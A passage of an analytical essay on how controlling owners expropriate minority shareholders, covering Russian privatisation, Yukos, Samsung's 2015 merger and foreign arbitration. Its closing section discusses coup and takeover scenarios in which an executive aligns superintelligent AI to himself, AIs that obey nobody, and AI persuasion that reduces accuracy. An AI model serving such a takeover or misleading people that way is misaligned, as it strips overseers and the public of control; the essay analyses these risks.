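A third of the productive capital is gone, but the rich man has nearly three times as much as before. That outweighs his lower consumption, so he is better off with weak courts. In Sonin's model, people below a certain level of wealth want full public protection, and above that level, the richer someone is, the less protection he wants.

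This result depends on having weaker people to rob. If four men as rich as the first replace the eighty, each gets back only what he invested, and all five have wasted a third of their wealth on protection, so they would all prefer honest courts. Sonin finds that growing inequality can have a similar effect, because the rich gain less from theft once they own most of what there is to take. The reformers predicted roughly this, but here it happens after the theft. Even then, the economy can settle into lasting inequality with weak courts if the rich have enough influence over politics.

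Natural resources make this worse. The same friendly official can help an owner win an oil field, an import tariff or a government loan, so when more of these prizes are available, owners invest more in befriending officials and less in production.

Sonin developed the model with Russia's new tycoons in mind, and one of his examples shows that a demand for law may mean little. In 1997, during a fight over the telecoms company Svyazinvest, Vladimir Potanin's Unexim group announced a struggle for the rule of law. That December, the controllers of Sidanko, led by Potanin, proposed the dilution that Hermitage fought. Sonin also quotes Stiglitz's remark that the tycoons demanded the rule of law only as their influence over Russia's rulers waned.

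The model leaves out the danger that the state will take a rich person's firm for itself. In the model, the state only protects property well or badly.

### Owners who doubt that the law will come

Hoff and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, no owner is strong enough to buy special protection from the state, but owners can bring about the rule of law by supporting it together. Each owner controls a firm and chooses whether to build it up or strip its assets. Those who build need the law and support it, while those who strip assets have no use for it and may oppose it if it would stop them.

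In their numerical example, building a firm pays 1 under the rule of law and 1/4 without it. Stripping its assets pays between 0 and 1, depending on the owner's talent for it, and owners are spread evenly over that range. If a share *x* of owners strip assets, the chance that the rule of law will be established is (1 − *x*)². Every owner would do at least as well by building under the rule of law as by stripping assets without it.

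If everyone builds, the law is certain to come, and nobody has a reason to strip assets. But if owners suspect that 10% of them will strip, the chance of law falls to 81% and the expected payoff from building falls to about 0.86. The 14% of owners who can get more than that by stripping then strip. Once owners expect 14% to strip, the expected payoff from building falls to about 0.80, and 20% strip. The process continues until two-thirds of owners are stripping and the chance of law is one in nine.

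A few owners who support the law unconditionally can make a large difference. If 10% of owners always build, the share of builders settles at about 48% instead of 33%, and the chance of the rule of law roughly doubles to 23%. Conversely, a privatisation that hands firms to a few known crooks can discourage many other owners from building.

Owners who could move money abroad had even less reason to build. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15–20 billion a year between 1995 and 2001, or about 5% of national income. As Hoff and Stiglitz point out, an asset stripper could use the lack of law at home to take the money and another country's law to keep it, while a builder's factory had to stay in Russia.

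The rich man in Sonin's table loses from honest courts, so promising reform only gives him a reason to resist it. Hoff and Stiglitz's owners would gain from honest courts but do not expect them, so a credible government might change their behaviour quickly. Both mechanisms probably operated in Russia. Hoff and Stiglitz also report that countries with large fuel and mineral exports had weaker property rights, which fits either model. But they had data for only 14 countries, and they acknowledge that weak law may hold back manufacturing and leave a country more dependent on raw materials.

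### What firms said in 1999

In the summer of 1999, interviewers for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development questioned managers and owners of firms in 22 formerly communist countries. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, used the answers to measure what they call state capture, in which firms pay officials privately to shape laws, decrees and regulations, so the measure excludes capture by means other than payment.

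They measured it in two ways. The first asked firms whether their business had suffered significant effects from six practices:

- the sale of parliamentary votes
- the sale of presidential decrees
- the sale of rulings in criminal cases
- the sale of rulings in commercial cases
- illicit payments to political parties
- the central bank's mishandling of funds

Each country's score was the average share of firms reporting such effects. The second measure classed firms as "captors" if they said that firms like them made such payments to influence the rules.

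Russia was one of eleven countries with high scores. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored low, probably because their governments were so dominant that private firms had little chance of capturing them. A low score therefore does not mean that an owner is safe, since the state may threaten him more than other firms do.

In the high-capture countries, captor firms grew faster than other firms, and their property became more secure. In the other countries, captors did worse than firms that did not pay. But Hellman and colleagues estimate that high capture reduced the growth of the whole business sector by about ten percentage points over three years, and they find that it slowed other firms' progress towards secure property. Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev report a similar pattern within Russia, where small businesses' share of employment and retail sales fell as capture in a region increased.

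The captors were mostly new private firms competing with large, older firms that already had close ties to the state. New firms with insecure property were almost twice as likely to become captors as those with better protection. So the reformers were right that insecure owners would look for protection, but many bought it for themselves. This also complicates Sonin's account, because the buyers were not always the firms that started out strongest.

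These results have some weaknesses. A manager may not know who bought a decree, and Hellman and colleagues accept that the country scores rely partly on speculation about other firms. Managers may also lie about their own bribes. Corrupt officials may prefer to deal with firms that are already growing, in which case the payments did not cause all of the captors' growth. Capture alone cannot explain all of the difference between high-capture and low-capture countries, because these countries differed in many other ways.

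Hellman and colleagues expect political freedom to do more than the owners to reduce state capture. They estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce a country's capture score by 15–30 percentage points. In the United States, too, much of the pressure against captured courts and legislatures came from voters.

### Yukos after 1999

By 2000, Mikhail Khodorkovsky looked like the owner the reformers had hoped for. After the dilutions of 1998–99, Yukos began publishing accounts that met American standards, appointed foreign directors and paid large dividends. In 2002 he and his partners disclosed that they controlled about 60% of Yukos through their holding company, Group Menatep. The company's market value rose from a few hundred million dollars in 1999 to more than $30 billion in 2003.

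At that price, a 60% stake was worth about $18 billion. Kraakman and colleagues had estimated that Khodorkovsky skimmed about $1 billion from Yukos in 1996, so he would have needed eighteen years at that rate to take as much. Better governance explains only part of the increase, because higher oil prices raised the value of every Russian oil company. But governance mattered for his plans, because he wanted to sell a large stake to an American oil company, which would pay only for profits it expected to receive.

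Outside shareholders gained from this because Khodorkovsky, like Potanin at Sidanko, wanted something from foreigners. He may also have started to want a different kind of state. He paid for civic groups and opposition parties, and in February 2003 he complained about official corruption to Vladimir Putin at a televised meeting. But Yukos was also lobbying parliament against higher oil taxes, so an official could easily see him as another businessman trying to capture the state.

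In July 2000, Putin had already responded to business leaders' complaints by telling them that "you have yourselves formed this very state". Hellman and Kaufmann quote the remark in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*.

Police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky himself in October. In December, the tax authorities reopened Yukos's taxes for 2000. Yukos had been selling its oil through trading companies registered in low-tax regions such as Mordovia, where they did little real business. The authorities treated the trading companies' income as Yukos's own and demanded the unpaid tax with penalties and interest. Claims for later years brought the total to more than $20 billion. Courts froze the company's assets, which made it much harder for Yukos to raise the money by selling them.

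In December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, which produced about 60% of Yukos's oil. Baikalfinansgrup, an unknown company registered only weeks before, won with a bid of about $9.4 billion. Within days, the state oil company Rosneft bought Baikalfinansgrup. In 1999, outside shareholders of Yuganskneftegaz and other producers had been unable to vote against issuing new shares to unknown offshore companies. Khodorkovsky was now in a similar position, facing a court friendly to his opponents and an unknown buyer.

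A Russian court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006, and the company ceased to exist in 2007. The other shareholders, who had owned about 40% of it, also lost their money. The reforms that had restrained the company's controller could not protect them from the state.

### What foreign tribunals gave the owners

Khodorkovsky's partners and the other shareholders then turned to judges whom the Russian government did not control.

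| Where they claimed | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | €1.87 billion for Yukos's shareholders (2014) | Russia's Constitutional Court held in 2017 that Russia need not pay |
| Arbitration in The Hague | About $50 billion for three companies that had held Menatep's side's shares (2014) | Russia's Dutch challenges failed in 2025, but it has not paid |
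| Arbitrations in Stockholm | About $3.5 million (2010) and $2 million (2012) for small groups of outside investors | Swedish courts held that the arbitrators had lacked jurisdiction |

In its main judgment, in 2011, the European Court of Human Rights upheld only some of Yukos's complaints. It found that Russia had given the company too little time to prepare its defence, imposed some unlawful penalties for 2000 and 2001, and collected the tax debt disproportionately. But it accepted that the tax claims had a basis in Russian law and did not find it proven that the state had misused the proceedings to destroy the company.

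The arbitrators in The Hague went further and concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. They put the claimants' loss at $66.7 billion, then deducted a quarter because Yukos's abuse of the low-tax regions had contributed to its downfall. Both rulings suggest that Yukos had real tax liabilities, which gave the state lawful grounds to open a case. Many large Russian companies had used similar schemes, so officials could probably have found such grounds against most of them.

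The Hague claimants relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Russians had set up the claimant companies but registered them in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, so the arbitrators treated the companies as foreign. A Russian pensioner who held Yukos shares in her own name could not have used the treaty. Offshore companies had helped controllers hide what they took in the 1990s, and now gave the same men access to a tribunal that most small shareholders could not use.

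Russia had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and it argued in the Dutch courts that it had therefore never agreed to arbitrate. A district court accepted this in 2016 and annulled the award, but an appeal court restored it in 2020. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected most of Russia's objections but referred an allegation that the claimants had won by fraud to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which dismissed it in February 2024. The Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in October 2025. By then, interest had taken the debt to more than $65 billion.

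The former owners have collected very little money from the award. They have pursued Russian state property in several countries, but the law of state immunity generally protects embassies and central-bank reserves, so they cannot simply collect from the roughly $300 billion of Russian reserves that Western governments froze in 2022. In February 2025, the English Court of Appeal ruled that Russia could not use immunity to stop the award from being recognised in England, but the former owners still have to find assets they can seize.

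Property that was already abroad was better protected. Yukos's Dutch subsidiary sold its majority stake in a Lithuanian oil refinery to a Polish company in 2006 for about $1.5 billion. Yukos's former managers fought the Russian bankruptcy receiver for control of the Dutch companies, and the Dutch courts refused to recognise the receiver's authority. This supports Hoff and Stiglitz's point about capital flight, because an owner who expects the state to seize his firm is much safer with money in the Netherlands than with a right to sue there.

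### The next owners

Other tycoons saw from Yukos's fate that political influence could stop protecting them. Russia's main business association expressed alarm at Khodorkovsky's arrest, but its members mounted no lasting joint resistance. In 2005 Roman Abramovich and his partners sold most of the oil company Sibneft to state-controlled Gazprom for about $13 billion. Selling while the state was still willing to pay made sense for an individual owner but did nothing to protect the others.

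The Russian state has taken many more firms since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Prosecutors usually sue in a Russian court, claiming that an owner acquired a firm through a flawed privatisation or corruption, or that foreigners control a strategic asset. In 2025, courts gave the state Domodedovo, one of Moscow's main airports, and Konstantin Strukov's controlling stake in the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto. The Moscow law firm NSP estimated in mid-2025 that the state had taken assets worth 3.9 trillion roubles in three years. That is about $50 billion, roughly what the Hague arbitrators awarded for Yukos.

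Owners have asked for legal protection against these suits. The business association has campaigned for a ten-year time limit on challenges to privatisations, most of which took place in the 1990s. A court applying this rule would only have to check a date. But in October 2024 the Constitutional Court held that ordinary time limits do not apply to suits over corruption, so prosecutors who want a firm can avoid those limits by describing their claim as a corruption case.

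Dominant owners did learn that they could be next, and some began to ask for legal protection, which supports the reformers. But a time limit on challenges to old privatisations is closer to an amnesty than to an impartial court. It would stop the state from reopening the deals that made these men rich, and it would do nothing for a minority shareholder whom one of them cheated last year. An impartial court might help her, but it might also reopen those deals.

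Even owners who wanted impartial courts would have found it hard to act together. Suppose ten men each own a firm worth 10, and the state will seize one of the firms this year, chosen at random. Each man's expected loss is 1. If the state then sells the firm for 4 to one of the ten, again chosen at random, the buyer gains 6. Each man's expected gain from the sale is therefore 0.6, which reduces his expected loss to 0.4. If protesting costs him 0.5, it isn't worth it even if it would certainly save this year's victim. It would be worth it if it stopped the seizures for good, but no single owner can count on that.

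A seizure that enriches other businessmen gives some of them a reason to support the next one. In 2024 the Russian state seized the car dealer Rolf from owners linked to its founder, and later that year sold it to Umar Kremlev, a boxing official, for about 35 billion roubles. Fear may matter more than gain, however, since Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

Russia's owners may simply have needed more time to want impartial courts. In Sonin's model, people want better protection when the future is worth more to them, and Yukos was moving in that direction before 2003. A stronger group of owners, with less to hide and a government that needed their support, might have obtained courts that also protected small shareholders. But Yukos had become honest mainly to please foreign buyers, and this change had little to do with whether judges were independent. When Khodorkovsky needed an independent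 judge, the government had no reason to give him one.

Other owners could protect themselves without reforming the courts by staying loyal, keeping money abroad or agreeing to settle their disputes under foreign law. Boris Berezovsky, one of the most influential businessmen of the Yeltsin years, sued Abramovich in London for more than $5 billion and lost in 2012. Both men could afford a long trial before an English judge, which few minority shareholders in a Siberian oil producer could have done.

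## Samsung's 2015 merger and the public pension fund's vote

South Korea's courts are far more independent than Russia's, and they have jailed former presidents and the heads of some of the country's largest companies. Yet in 2015 the family that controlled Samsung, the largest business group, completed a merger that probably cost many outside shareholders money. A public pension fund held the deciding votes, and the government told it to vote for the merger.

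The fullest accounts come from two rulings on a claim by Elliott, an American hedge fund that owned 7.12% of one of the merging companies. *Award* (Heiskanen, Garibaldi and Thomas, 2023) is the arbitrators' decision, and *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP* (Foxton, 2026) is an English judge's review of it.

### A ratio set by share prices

Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, had a heart attack in May 2014. His son Lee Jae-yong was the likely successor but would owe a very large tax bill if he inherited his father's shares. The son owned 23% of Cheil Industries, a fashion, catering and leisure company. He had no shares in Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company that held about 4% of Samsung Electronics, the group's most valuable firm. If Cheil took over C&T, he would gain influence over that 4% without buying any shares.

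In May 2015 the two boards agreed that Cheil would issue 0.35 of its shares for each C&T share. A legal formula set the ratio from recent average share prices, which were 55,767 won for C&T and 159,294 won for Cheil.

Suppose a woman owned 1,000 C&T shares and no Cheil shares. At the formula's prices, her holding was worth 55.8 million won, or about $50,000, and she received 350 shares in the merged company worth the same amount. She lost only if the market had undervalued C&T relative to Cheil, as the pension fund's own researchers thought it had. The table keeps the merged company's value at 30.2 trillion won, the two companies' combined value at the formula's prices, and changes only the exchange ratio.

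| Ratio | Where it comes from | Value of her holding | Lee Jae-yong's stake in the merged company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | The merger terms | 55.8 million won | 16.6% |
| 0.46 | The fund's final estimate | 67.5 million won | 15.2% |
| 0.64 | The fund's first estimate | 82.3 million won | 13.4% |

If 0.64 was the fair ratio, she received about a third less than she should have. In total, about 4.1 trillion won in value moved from C&T's shareholders to Cheil's, and Lee gained nearly 1 trillion won of it. Someone who owned the same percentage of both companies would have lost nothing.

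With a price formula, no judge has to value the companies, which is what Kraakman and Black wanted from their rules for Russia. But the controller chooses when to apply the formula. The Korean Corporate Governance Service, which advises shareholders on how to vote, found that C&T's shares were at a five-year low relative to the book value of its assets. Investors had expected such a merger since 2014, and one analyst thought that fear of it was holding down C&T's share price. If so, the formula gave C&T's shareholders worse terms because investors had feared a bad deal.

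Many people thought the terms were reasonable. At least 21 Korean securities analysts viewed the merger favourably, and both companies' shares rose by about 15% after the announcement. South Korea's expert in the arbitration took the rise as a sign that investors expected the merged company to be more profitable. Elliott's expert replied that the gain soon disappeared. Even a lasting gain would not show that the ratio was fair, because a merger can create value and still give one company's shareholders too little of it.

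### The deciding votes

The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast at C&T's meeting on 17 July 2015, and it received 69.5%. The National Pension Service, which held 11.2% of C&T, cast 17.5 million of the 92 million votes in favour. The merger would have failed without those votes, since support would have been 56% if the fund had voted against and just under 65% if it had not voted.

In June C&T sold shares it held in itself, about 5.8% of the company, to KCC, a friendly building-materials maker. A company cannot vote its own shares, but a buyer can, so the sale added votes for the merger. Without KCC's votes, support would have been about 67.3%, barely enough to pass.

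The National Pension Service invests compulsory contributions from working-age Koreans, and in 2015 it had 21 million contributors and reserves of about $520 billion. Its rules required it to oppose mergers likely to damage shareholder value and to refer difficult votes to a committee of nine outside experts. In June of that year the committee had opposed a similar merger at SK, another family-controlled group. A self-enforcing rule depends on large outside shareholders like the Service. The Service also had a financial reason to vote no, because it owned about 11.2% of C&T but only 4.8% of Cheil. For every 100 won that the merger moved from C&T's shareholders to Cheil's, the Service would lose 6.4 won.

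On 29 June President Park Geun-hye told her aides to "take good care of the NPS voting rights". Foxton finds that she meant the merger should go through and that the aides understood this. The next day, officials from the health ministry, which supervises the NPS, passed the instruction to the NPS's chief investment officer, Hong Wan-seon. They also told staff not to mention the minister's involvement.

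Ministry officials then predicted that the experts would split four to four, with one abstention, so they insisted that an internal committee chaired by Hong decide instead. Some of the Service's staff protested, but the ministry ignored them.

The committee needed a reason to vote yes, but the researchers' first estimate of a fair ratio, a range of 0.40 to 0.89, excluded the actual ratio of 0.35. The range in their final report started at 0.34 and so included it. Their central estimate of 0.46 still implied a loss, so they also had to find about 2 trillion won of benefits from the merger to offset it. According to the Service's own 2018 audit, they reached that figure in four hours by repeatedly raising the assumed growth in sales.

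On 10 July, eight of the committee's twelve members voted for the merger. If two of the eight had voted differently, fewer than the required seven would have agreed, and the experts would have decided instead. Hong had urged at least four members to view the merger favourably.

Park later said she had found it worrying that a foreign hedge fund was attacking a leading Korean company. She may have been sincere, but a sincere official can still serve the party she should restrain. In the model of bribed judges, the controller has to outbid his victim for each judge. Samsung's controllers needed only the president, because her order reached all of the Service's staff through the ministry.

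### Why the civil courts did not help

Before the vote, Elliott asked the Seoul Central District Court to stop C&T's meeting and to block the sale of shares to KCC. The court refused both requests, and the Seoul High Court rejected the last appeal the day before the meeting. The judges held that Elliott had not shown the ratio to be manifestly unfair, and they took the rise in C&T's share price as a sign of the market's approval.

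Nothing in these rulings suggests that anyone had captured the judges. They applied a formula the law prescribed, and the evidence about the pension fund was still inside the government. Elliott had also asked two regulators to investigate the merger. A third, the Financial Supervisory Service, concluded that Elliott might have broken the rule on disclosing stakes above 5%, and prosecutors later investigated Elliott.

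Shareholders who sued after the merger also lost, although they had better evidence. In October 2017 the Seoul Central District Court refused to annul the merger, even though a criminal court had already convicted the minister and Hong. It held that the ratio followed the statutory formula, that helping the family's succession was not in itself an improper purpose, and that there was no evidence the Service's chairman knew of the interference.

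In October 2022 the same court dismissed one damages claim by former C&T shareholders because it found little proof that Hong had affected the committee's votes. That finding is hard to reconcile with the criminal case, in which the Seoul High Court found that a considerable number of committee members would have voted no if they had known that the benefits were made up. To win damages, shareholders had to show that the interference changed the result.

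### The bribery cases and the merger charges

The evidence came out because of a different scandal. In late 2016, Korean media alleged that Samsung and other groups had made corrupt payments to benefit Choi Soon-sil, a confidante of Park's, including money for the equestrian training of Choi's daughter. Parliament impeached Park, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017. A special prosecutor's investigation led to the first three cases below.

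| Charge | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with the pension fund's vote | Health minister Moon Hyung-pyo and Hong | Two and a half years in prison each; Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2022 |
| Taking bribes and abusing power | Park | 20 years for these offences; pardoned in December 2021 |
| Paying bribes | Lee Jae-yong | Two and a half years; pardoned in August 2022 |
| Share manipulation and accounting fraud connected with the merger | Lee and others | Acquitted in 2024; Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 17 July 2025 |

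In the bribery convictions, the courts linked Samsung's payments to help with Lee's succession in general, which does not establish that he bought the pension fund's vote. In Park's case, the Seoul High Court reasoned that the merger was already settled when she asked Lee for money at a private meeting on 25 July 2015, eight days after the vote. Foxton thinks that Park and Lee probably discussed the merger at a meeting in September 2014, and that Lee obtained her support there. He did not decide whether Lee offered anything in return.

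Lee's acquittal does not clear the officials either. Prosecutors had charged him over how Samsung prepared and promoted the merger, and the Seoul High Court found that the merger had business aims besides securing his control. The court saw a strong possibility that Samsung's campaign was a lawful response to a fight with Elliott. Foxton points out that this possibility is enough for reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, but a civil court could still find on the balance of probabilities that the succession was a motive.

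Lee spent a total of about a year and a half in prison. When President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him, the government said the country needed business leaders to help overcome an economic crisis. That judgement may have been fair, but it also means that a controller can become too important to punish fully. Lee kept his stake in the merged company throughout.

### Awards that taxpayers pay

Elliott and another American investor, Mason, had a legal option that Korean shareholders lacked. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea lets investors from one country bring claims against the other's government before arbitrators. Elliott asked for $770 million, according to The Korea Times (2023). In June 2023 the arbitrators, Heiskanen and colleagues, awarded it damages, later corrected to $48.5 million, plus interest and costs. Four days before the award, the Seoul High Court had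 rejected an appeal by former C&T shareholders seeking damages over the same vote.

South Korea challenged the award in London, arguing that it was not responsible for the Service's vote. KED Global's *S.Korea files to revoke PCA ruling in favor of Elliott* (2023) reports that the justice ministry described the Service as only another shareholder. In February 2026 Foxton partly agreed. According to Solicitors Journal's *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates*, he held that the Service was not part of the state and that any private owner of shares has the right to vote them. The case went back to the arbitrators, who still had to consider the conduct of the president and the ministry.

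On 30 September 2026 the arbitrators found that the government's intervention had caused Elliott's loss and awarded the same damages as before. In late October South Korea decided not to challenge the ruling. It will pay about 153 billion won ($114 million) plus interest, according to The Korea Times' *Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case* (2026).

Mason's arbitrators had relied on the government's conduct from the start. In April 2024 they found that without that conduct, the experts would have decided the Service's vote and rejected the merger. They awarded Mason about $32 million plus interest and costs. A Singapore court dismissed South Korea's challenge in 2025, and the government did not appeal.

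The former owners of Yukos won far more in The Hague, but Russia has refused to pay them. South Korea accepted the result after using every appeal it thought worthwhile, so a much smaller award was worth more to its holder. However, the money comes from taxpayers, including the C&T shareholders who lost in Seoul. The awards may make ministers more careful, but the controller pays nothing unless the government recovers the money from those who benefited.

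### Who recovered money

Korean law gave any shareholder who opposed the merger, Korean or foreign, the right to sell their shares to C&T. The company offered 57,234 won a share. Elliott and several other shareholders asked a court for more, and in 2016 the Seoul High Court raised the price to 66,602 won. The court based this on C&T's share price from December 2014, before expectations of the merger were likely to have distorted it. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2022.

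The holder of 1,000 shares would have received an extra 9.4 million won, or 16%, if she had gone to court. Elliott settled early, but its agreement entitled it to any higher price that other dissenters obtained. On its 7.7 million shares, the difference came to about 72 billion won before tax. The company paid this part of Elliott's recovery, which did not depend on a treaty.

To use this right, however, a shareholder had to oppose the merger and demand a buy-out within twenty days of the vote. Most did neither. According to Korean press reports, support among small shareholders was 88%, and about a third of foreign shareholders also voted yes. Most shareholders, Korean and foreign, therefore recovered nothing. Only American investors could claim damages under that treaty for the government's interference, but shareholders of any nationality could get the higher buy-out price if they had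 objected in time and were willing to wait six years.

The pension fund's contributors were the largest group of Koreans affected. Elliott's expert estimated that the merger cost the Service between 552 and 617 billion won, but he assumed that C&T was worth far more than its market price. In September 2024 the Service sued Lee, Samsung C&T, the former minister and others, initially for only about 500 million won.

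South Korea therefore corrected some of the capture. Its courts punished the president, the minister and the investment chief, whereas Russian courts punished no one powerful over the Yukos share issues. But the punishments depended on a scandal that might never have become public, and they came too late to change who controlled Samsung. A controller in Lee's position who considered only the money would probably still think the merger worthwhile.

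### New duties for directors

The merger also exposed a gap in company law. The Commercial Act required directors to act faithfully for the company, and Korean courts generally did not extend this duty to shareholders. An exchange ratio can move trillions of won from one company's shareholders to the other's without costing either company anything, so directors could approve an unfair ratio without breaching their duty.

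In July 2025 the National Assembly extended directors' duty to shareholders and required directors to protect all shareholders' interests and treat them fairly. An acting president had vetoed a similar bill that April. By then South Korea had about 14 million individual investors, and the new president, Lee Jae-myung, had campaigned for their votes. This fits Coffee's view that such laws come once there are enough shareholders to demand them.

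A second amendment, in August 2025, stopped large listed companies from opting out of cumulative voting, which lets a sizeable minority elect a director. The ruling party then introduced a bill requiring companies to cancel most of the shares they buy back, which would prevent sales like the one to KCC.

Under the new duty, C&T's shareholders would have had a stronger claim against the directors who chose the merger's timing. But the shareholders would still have needed a judge to find the terms unfair, and the courts had accepted the merger ratio because it followed a formula in a different law, the Capital Markets Act.

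Changes to directors' duties also do nothing about pressure on the pension fund. The Service changed its rules in 2018 so that any three of the nine experts could demand that the group decide a vote. That rule might have stopped the merger in 2015, since the experts' chairman objected strongly to being bypassed. But the health minister appointed the experts, so a government with more time to prepare could have chosen people who would vote as it wished.

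## Superintelligent controllers: who would police them, and what leverage owners would keep

All of these controllers depended on other people. Jay Gould lost the Erie when his own directors turned on him, and Vladimir Potanin gave way at Sidanko because he wanted BP as a partner. Samsung's merger needed a president, a minister and a committee to deliver the pension fund's vote. A controller with superintelligent AIs to draft the contracts, run the firm and guard the building would need far fewer people, so fewer could refuse him or inform on him.

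A few people might command such AIs, or the AIs might take orders from nobody. People who command AIs can still go to prison, and they may still want friends abroad. An AI that takes orders from nobody would not want such friends unless its training happened to make it want them.

### A few people who command AIs

Lermen (2026), in the LessWrong post *On Owning Galaxies*, argues against the idea that shares in today's AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. He imagines a chief executive who has got a superintelligent AI to follow his own wishes, and doubts that he would leave if the board invoked its legal right to remove him. On this view, whoever shapes what the AI wants holds the control rights, regardless of who owns the shares. Shareholders can elect directors, but that gives them no control over an AI that has not learned to obey the directors.

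In the comments under Lermen's post, the writer Scott Alexander agrees that people get nothing if the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. If it does follow their intentions, he thinks it will probably follow a "spec", the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. He expects the spec to require the AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board, which would later include the government. He argues that a chief executive could not easily name himself the AI's master in the spec, because the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government would all object.

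Alexander describes what a chief executive would need to stage a coup. The executive would have to replace the safety researchers with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world and him with it. They would have to retrain every important model, probably over months, without anyone telling the government. The company would also need a lead so large that all other companies and countries together could not stop it. Officials would be watching the executive if he waited until they understood the stakes, but starting early would mean keeping a second-rate team loyal for years. Alexander compares this to a hospital's chief executive getting his staff to poison the patients he dislikes.

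One commenter answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people. Alexander replied that several of OpenAI's safety teams had publicly criticised their boss, quit and founded competitors. Another commenter asked whether a whole company might align its AI to its own interests against everyone else's. That seems the more serious objection, since employees who would not help one man rob their colleagues might help with a plan that made them all rich.

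Alexander's argument depends on how many people have to cooperate. If each of 50 employees has an independent 90% chance of keeping a secret, all of them will keep it about one time in 200. Ten employees will keep it about 35% of the time, and three about 73%. The number needed will fall as AIs take over the research. Alexander mentions that conspirators could wait until AIs do most of the safety work, but he thinks this requires implausible assumptions about who has permission to do what. If he is right, a company's internal permissions protect shareholders, but the company can change those permissions.

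Another commenter cited *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, a committee of executives and officials controls the AIs, and the commenter could not see why shareholders would still matter. Alexander replied that any takeover would need help from part of the existing elite, possibly including the AI companies' largest shareholders, who might keep money in use for the same reasons they do now. His argument gives some reason to expect that shares will still be worth something, but it offers less reassurance to small shareholders, who would not be on the committee. In the Erie war and at Yukos, too, the large outsiders who could do real damage got private settlements.

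An AI could also help a controller take money from other owners without breaking its spec. Samsung's merger followed a statutory formula, and the controller gained by choosing when to apply it. An AI that always obeyed the law could search for thousands of such opportunities, or help its owner get the law changed.

### Capture without bribes

In the model of bribed judges, a controller wins when the power gap is large enough, and he can widen the gap lawfully if the state depends on his taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 70 of it from taxes on wages and 5 from the country's largest company. If wages disappear and the company's taxes rise to 40, the company can threaten to take away 40 instead of 5. Data centres and power stations are hard to move, so it would mostly threaten to build the next ones elsewhere.

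Delaware shows how a legislature can respond to a threat of this kind. Most large American companies are incorporated there, and fees and taxes from incorporation supply more than a quarter of the state's revenue. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package of about $56 billion at Tesla. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that year, and several other companies left or considered leaving. In March 2025 Delaware changed its company law so that most deals between a firm and its controller are safe from challenge if either disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders approve them. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court had required both. The new law also restricts which company records shareholders can demand.

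The law's defenders, who included the governor and many company lawyers, said that recent rulings had made it hard to predict which deals would survive a lawsuit, and that the law restored an earlier balance. Deals in which a controller buys out all the other shareholders still need both approvals, and judges can still review deals that no independent party has approved. The defenders can also point out that the Supreme Court restored Musk's pay in December 2025. So the law may be reasonable. But the legislature acted within weeks of hearing that companies might leave, and small shareholders had no comparable threat.

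*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to states. Governments look after citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs supply the revenue and the security forces, a government can neglect its citizens and lose little, even if it still holds elections.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) makes a similar argument about elites. Once they no longer depend on other people's labour, they have reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. The paper also describes how AI companies could gain power over governments. To compete with foreign rivals, countries exempt AI from ordinary regulation, and the exempt companies use this advantage to buy up others. They then become partners of the security services, and could punish a country by cutting off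 its access to AI. This requires the leading AI companies to be hard to catch up with, but elites could stop depending on other people's labour even if they weren't. The paper presents both processes as parts of an unlikely worst case.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think such arguments may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour it does not value highly, especially the elderly, which is good evidence that governments do not pay only those they need. But the people who fund pensions expect to grow old themselves, and a government still needs most of them. The Gulf oil monarchies may be a closer comparison, since they support their citizens generously with revenue that depends little on those citizens' work. However, the citizens have few ways to make them continue, and Equatorial Guinea's ruling family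 has shared its oil money far less.

Officials may also serve a controller without knowing it. If AIs run a firm and sign thousands of contracts a day, a regulator will need another AI to spot the inflated ones, and will have to trust whoever built it. In the earlier example, owners recovered their money about 66% of the time because four steps all had to work, and each worked nine times in ten. If the regulator, the lawyer, the judge and the bailiff all rely on one AI system that has a 90% chance of being sound, owners recover their money 90% of the time. But in the other 10% of cases, every owner in the country loses at once, and no official can detect the failure independently. In Alexander's hopeful scenario, policymakers also depend on AI, since they ask superintelligent AIs how to get through the transition safely and take the advice.

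A judge who doesn't consult AI still hears arguments from lawyers who do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how well 19 language models persuaded about 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the most effective methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

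The people in that study talked to an AI with nobody arguing the other side, whereas a judge hears both parties and has time to check their claims. If the shareholders' AI is as good as the controller's, much of the controller's advantage may disappear. The danger is greater if the controller keeps the best model for himself, because he could then use it to persuade honest judges who would refuse a bribe.

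### AIs that command themselves

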